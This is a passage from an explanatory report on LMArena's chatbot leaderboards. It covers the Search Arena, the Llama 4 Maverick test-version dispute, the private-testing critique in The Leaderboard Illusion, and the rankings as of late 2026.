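Some entries from that period are easier to interpret than Bard's. Reka Flash 21B, a February 2024 model from the startup Reka, appears twice on the text list, once labelled "Online". Arena (2026) ranked the online version 340th and the plain version 345th out of 427 entries on 22 November. The small gap suggests web access didn't help Reka's model much, though the two versions may have differed in other ways.

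In spring 2025 the Arena's researchers opened the Search Arena, at first as a tab on the older site. King and colleagues explained that people increasingly used chatbots with search to make decisions, while tests such as SimpleQA checked only whether a system had found the right fact. They did not mention Bard or complaints about the general ranking. The Search leaderboard opened on the main site on 6 August 2025.

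All regular Search Arena entries have web access, and Arena's listing policy sets no other special conditions for them. Three companies supplied the first systems. When King and colleagues wrote, the list had seven, from xAI, Anthropic, Perplexity, OpenAI and Google. It had grown to 13 entries by December 2025 and 23 by late March 2026.

King and colleagues analysed more than 24,000 prompts from over 11,000 users in 136 countries. Only about one in five was a simple factual question. Users also asked for product comparisons, recommendations, explanations and help with multi-step tasks. Many of these requests still depended on current facts, which Search Arena users asked for much more often than Text Arena users did.

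The separate ranking removes the advantage Bard had over opponents without web access. But each company uses its own search system, so a strong model with poor search could rank below a weaker model with good search.

On 26 August 2025 Arena said that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so it ranked search systems with the standard Bradley–Terry model, without style control, while it studied the difference. The search scores therefore also include any advantage from longer answers or more citations.

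### The Llama 4 mismatch

In April 2025 the Arena had another dispute, unrelated to web access. Meta had just launched its Llama 4 models, including one called Maverick. An entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" had placed high on the text leaderboard, but it was not the model Meta had released.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted on 8 April, the Arena's operators wrote that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles for public review, promised to add the downloadable version of Maverick, and said they were updating their policies as a result.

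The votes were presumably genuine, and people may have liked the experimental model's answers. But anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its ranking got a different model. This mismatch was more serious than Bard's, because the public could use Bard, but Meta had not released the model that earned the score.

The released version of Maverick ranked 260th on the text list in November 2026, four places above an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a version of DeepSeek-V3, both released within about two months of Maverick, ranked 96th and 177th.

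Before the dispute, the Arena already had a general rule that listed models be available to the public. By mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also covered services that one company builds on other companies' models. Such a service had to disclose the models it used and stay unchanged while on the leaderboard, where it was labeled "third-party". That version of the policy did not explicitly require a company's own test version to match its released model.

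By 30 April 2026 Arena had begun requiring providers that list a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the test version is identical to the one they will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. This rule would have covered a case like Llama 4, though it relies on the company's word unless someone notices a discrepancy.

Arena later narrowed the list further, to "first-party foundation models", meaning those entered by the companies that made them, in the version of its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* in force by October 2026. Arena also dropped the sentence that had let providers choose a system prompt, without saying whether they still can.

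### Private tests and unequal chances

A few weeks after the Llama 4 dispute, researchers from Cohere, Stanford, Princeton and other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which argued that companies competed under unequal conditions even when their entries were of the same kind. Willison linked the paper to the dispute, writing that dissatisfaction with the Arena had been growing for some time.

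One complaint concerned private testing. Companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, see the scores and publish only the best. This can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a company tests 50 versions that are all equally good, with 3,000 votes each. If about a third of the votes are ties, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The highest of 50 such scores will on average be about 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so

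2.25 × 5 ≈ 11 points

In its reply to the paper, Arena also estimated the boost at about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It rejected the paper's figure of more than 100 points, which came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen how widely the versions' scores varied. Arena also pointed out that the bias fades as new votes arrive. After another 3,000 votes, half the total would be free of the selection effect, and the expected boost would fall to between 5 and 6 points.

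Arena's objection to the 100-point figure is sound if the versions are equally good. If they differ in quality, a company can gain much more by choosing the best, and Arena considers this a legitimate improvement, which is reasonable when the company releases the version it chose. But private testing favours companies that can afford to build many versions, and it helps them find the one that Arena voters like most, which may not be the most capable.

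The researchers also entered one model twice and got scores of 1069 and 1054. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference could easily be chance. This is a good response to the charge of inconsistent scoring, but it doesn't address the complaint about private testing, because a company that could publish only the higher score would have gained 15 points over the lower one without improving its model.

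A second complaint was that makers of proprietary models received more of the Arena's data than makers of open models, and so could tune their systems to the questions Arena users ask. The paper reported that training on Arena data could improve performance by 112%. The Arena replied that this result came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI, and not from human votes. The experiment shows that the data can help on Arena-like questions, but not how many points it would add on the leaderboard.

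Arena denied favouring large companies. It said any provider could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It acknowledged showing the best models to users more often, but said it did so regardless of who made them. However, larger companies usually have more versions to test, so the same rules give them more opportunities.

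Arena continued to allow private tests of several versions and promised to say so explicitly in its policy. It also proposed marking a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. In September 2025, it introduced a broader rule that puts a "preliminary" tag on any released model it had tested anonymously, until the model has enough new votes. The tag indicates possible selection effects but doesn't show how many versions the company tried.

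### Both rankings in late 2026

On 22 November 2026 the text list had 427 entries and more than 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1527, 34 points above the model in fifteenth place, which gives it an expected score of 55% in battles between the two. The two older GPT-4 versions from the January 2024 dispute ranked 307th and 318th, and the developer API for Gemini Pro ranked 338th. Bard no longer seems to be on the list.

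Arena has not published a clear rule on whether text entries may use tools. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a paper on explaining Arena results, described the original format as "closed-book", although Bard and Perplexity's online models had web access. Arena's current policy still gives the Gemini app and ChatGPT as examples of services that qualify, and it doesn't mention web access. Google's old subscription chatbot, Gemini Advanced, and the online version of Reka Flash remain on the list.

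Most new models on the text list probably answer without searching, because Arena now has other places to test tools. In June 2026 it opened a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks by choosing and using tools. Arena gives them web search, a command line and the ability to write files, and ranks them on how well they do the work. The site can also automatically choose the right mode for a prompt, though users can turn this off and stay in the Text Arena. If the site sends questions about recent events to the Search Arena, web access should matter less in the general ranking than it did in 2024.

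Arena also now labels some differences between entries. On the image leaderboards, it added "[web-search]" to the name of a Google model in February 2026. On its coding leaderboard, the label "codex-harness" identifies OpenAI models running inside the company's Codex software. Labels such as "High" and "Max" on the text list distinguish settings of the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1503 at "High" and 1496 without the label, so readers can see that the setting made little difference to voters.

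The Search Arena had 335,858 votes by 26 March 2026. An entry from Anthropic led with 1254 points, 35 ahead of second place. Arena's rank spread put each of the next seven entries anywhere from second to eighth. A month earlier, CodeSOTA, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, had identified the leader as Claude Opus 4.6 Search. Arena has since added about twenty more entries. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which copies Arena's announcements, Amazon-Web-Search-Agent joined on 18 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the next day.

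GPT-6.2 Astra joined the text list on the same day under the same name. Many earlier search entries had names ending in "search" or "grounding", but since late April 2026 Arena has mostly used the plain model name on both lists. Readers have to check the leaderboard to know whether a model could search. Subtracting one score from the other doesn't show how much search helped, because Arena calculates the two sets of scores separately, from different opponents and prompts.
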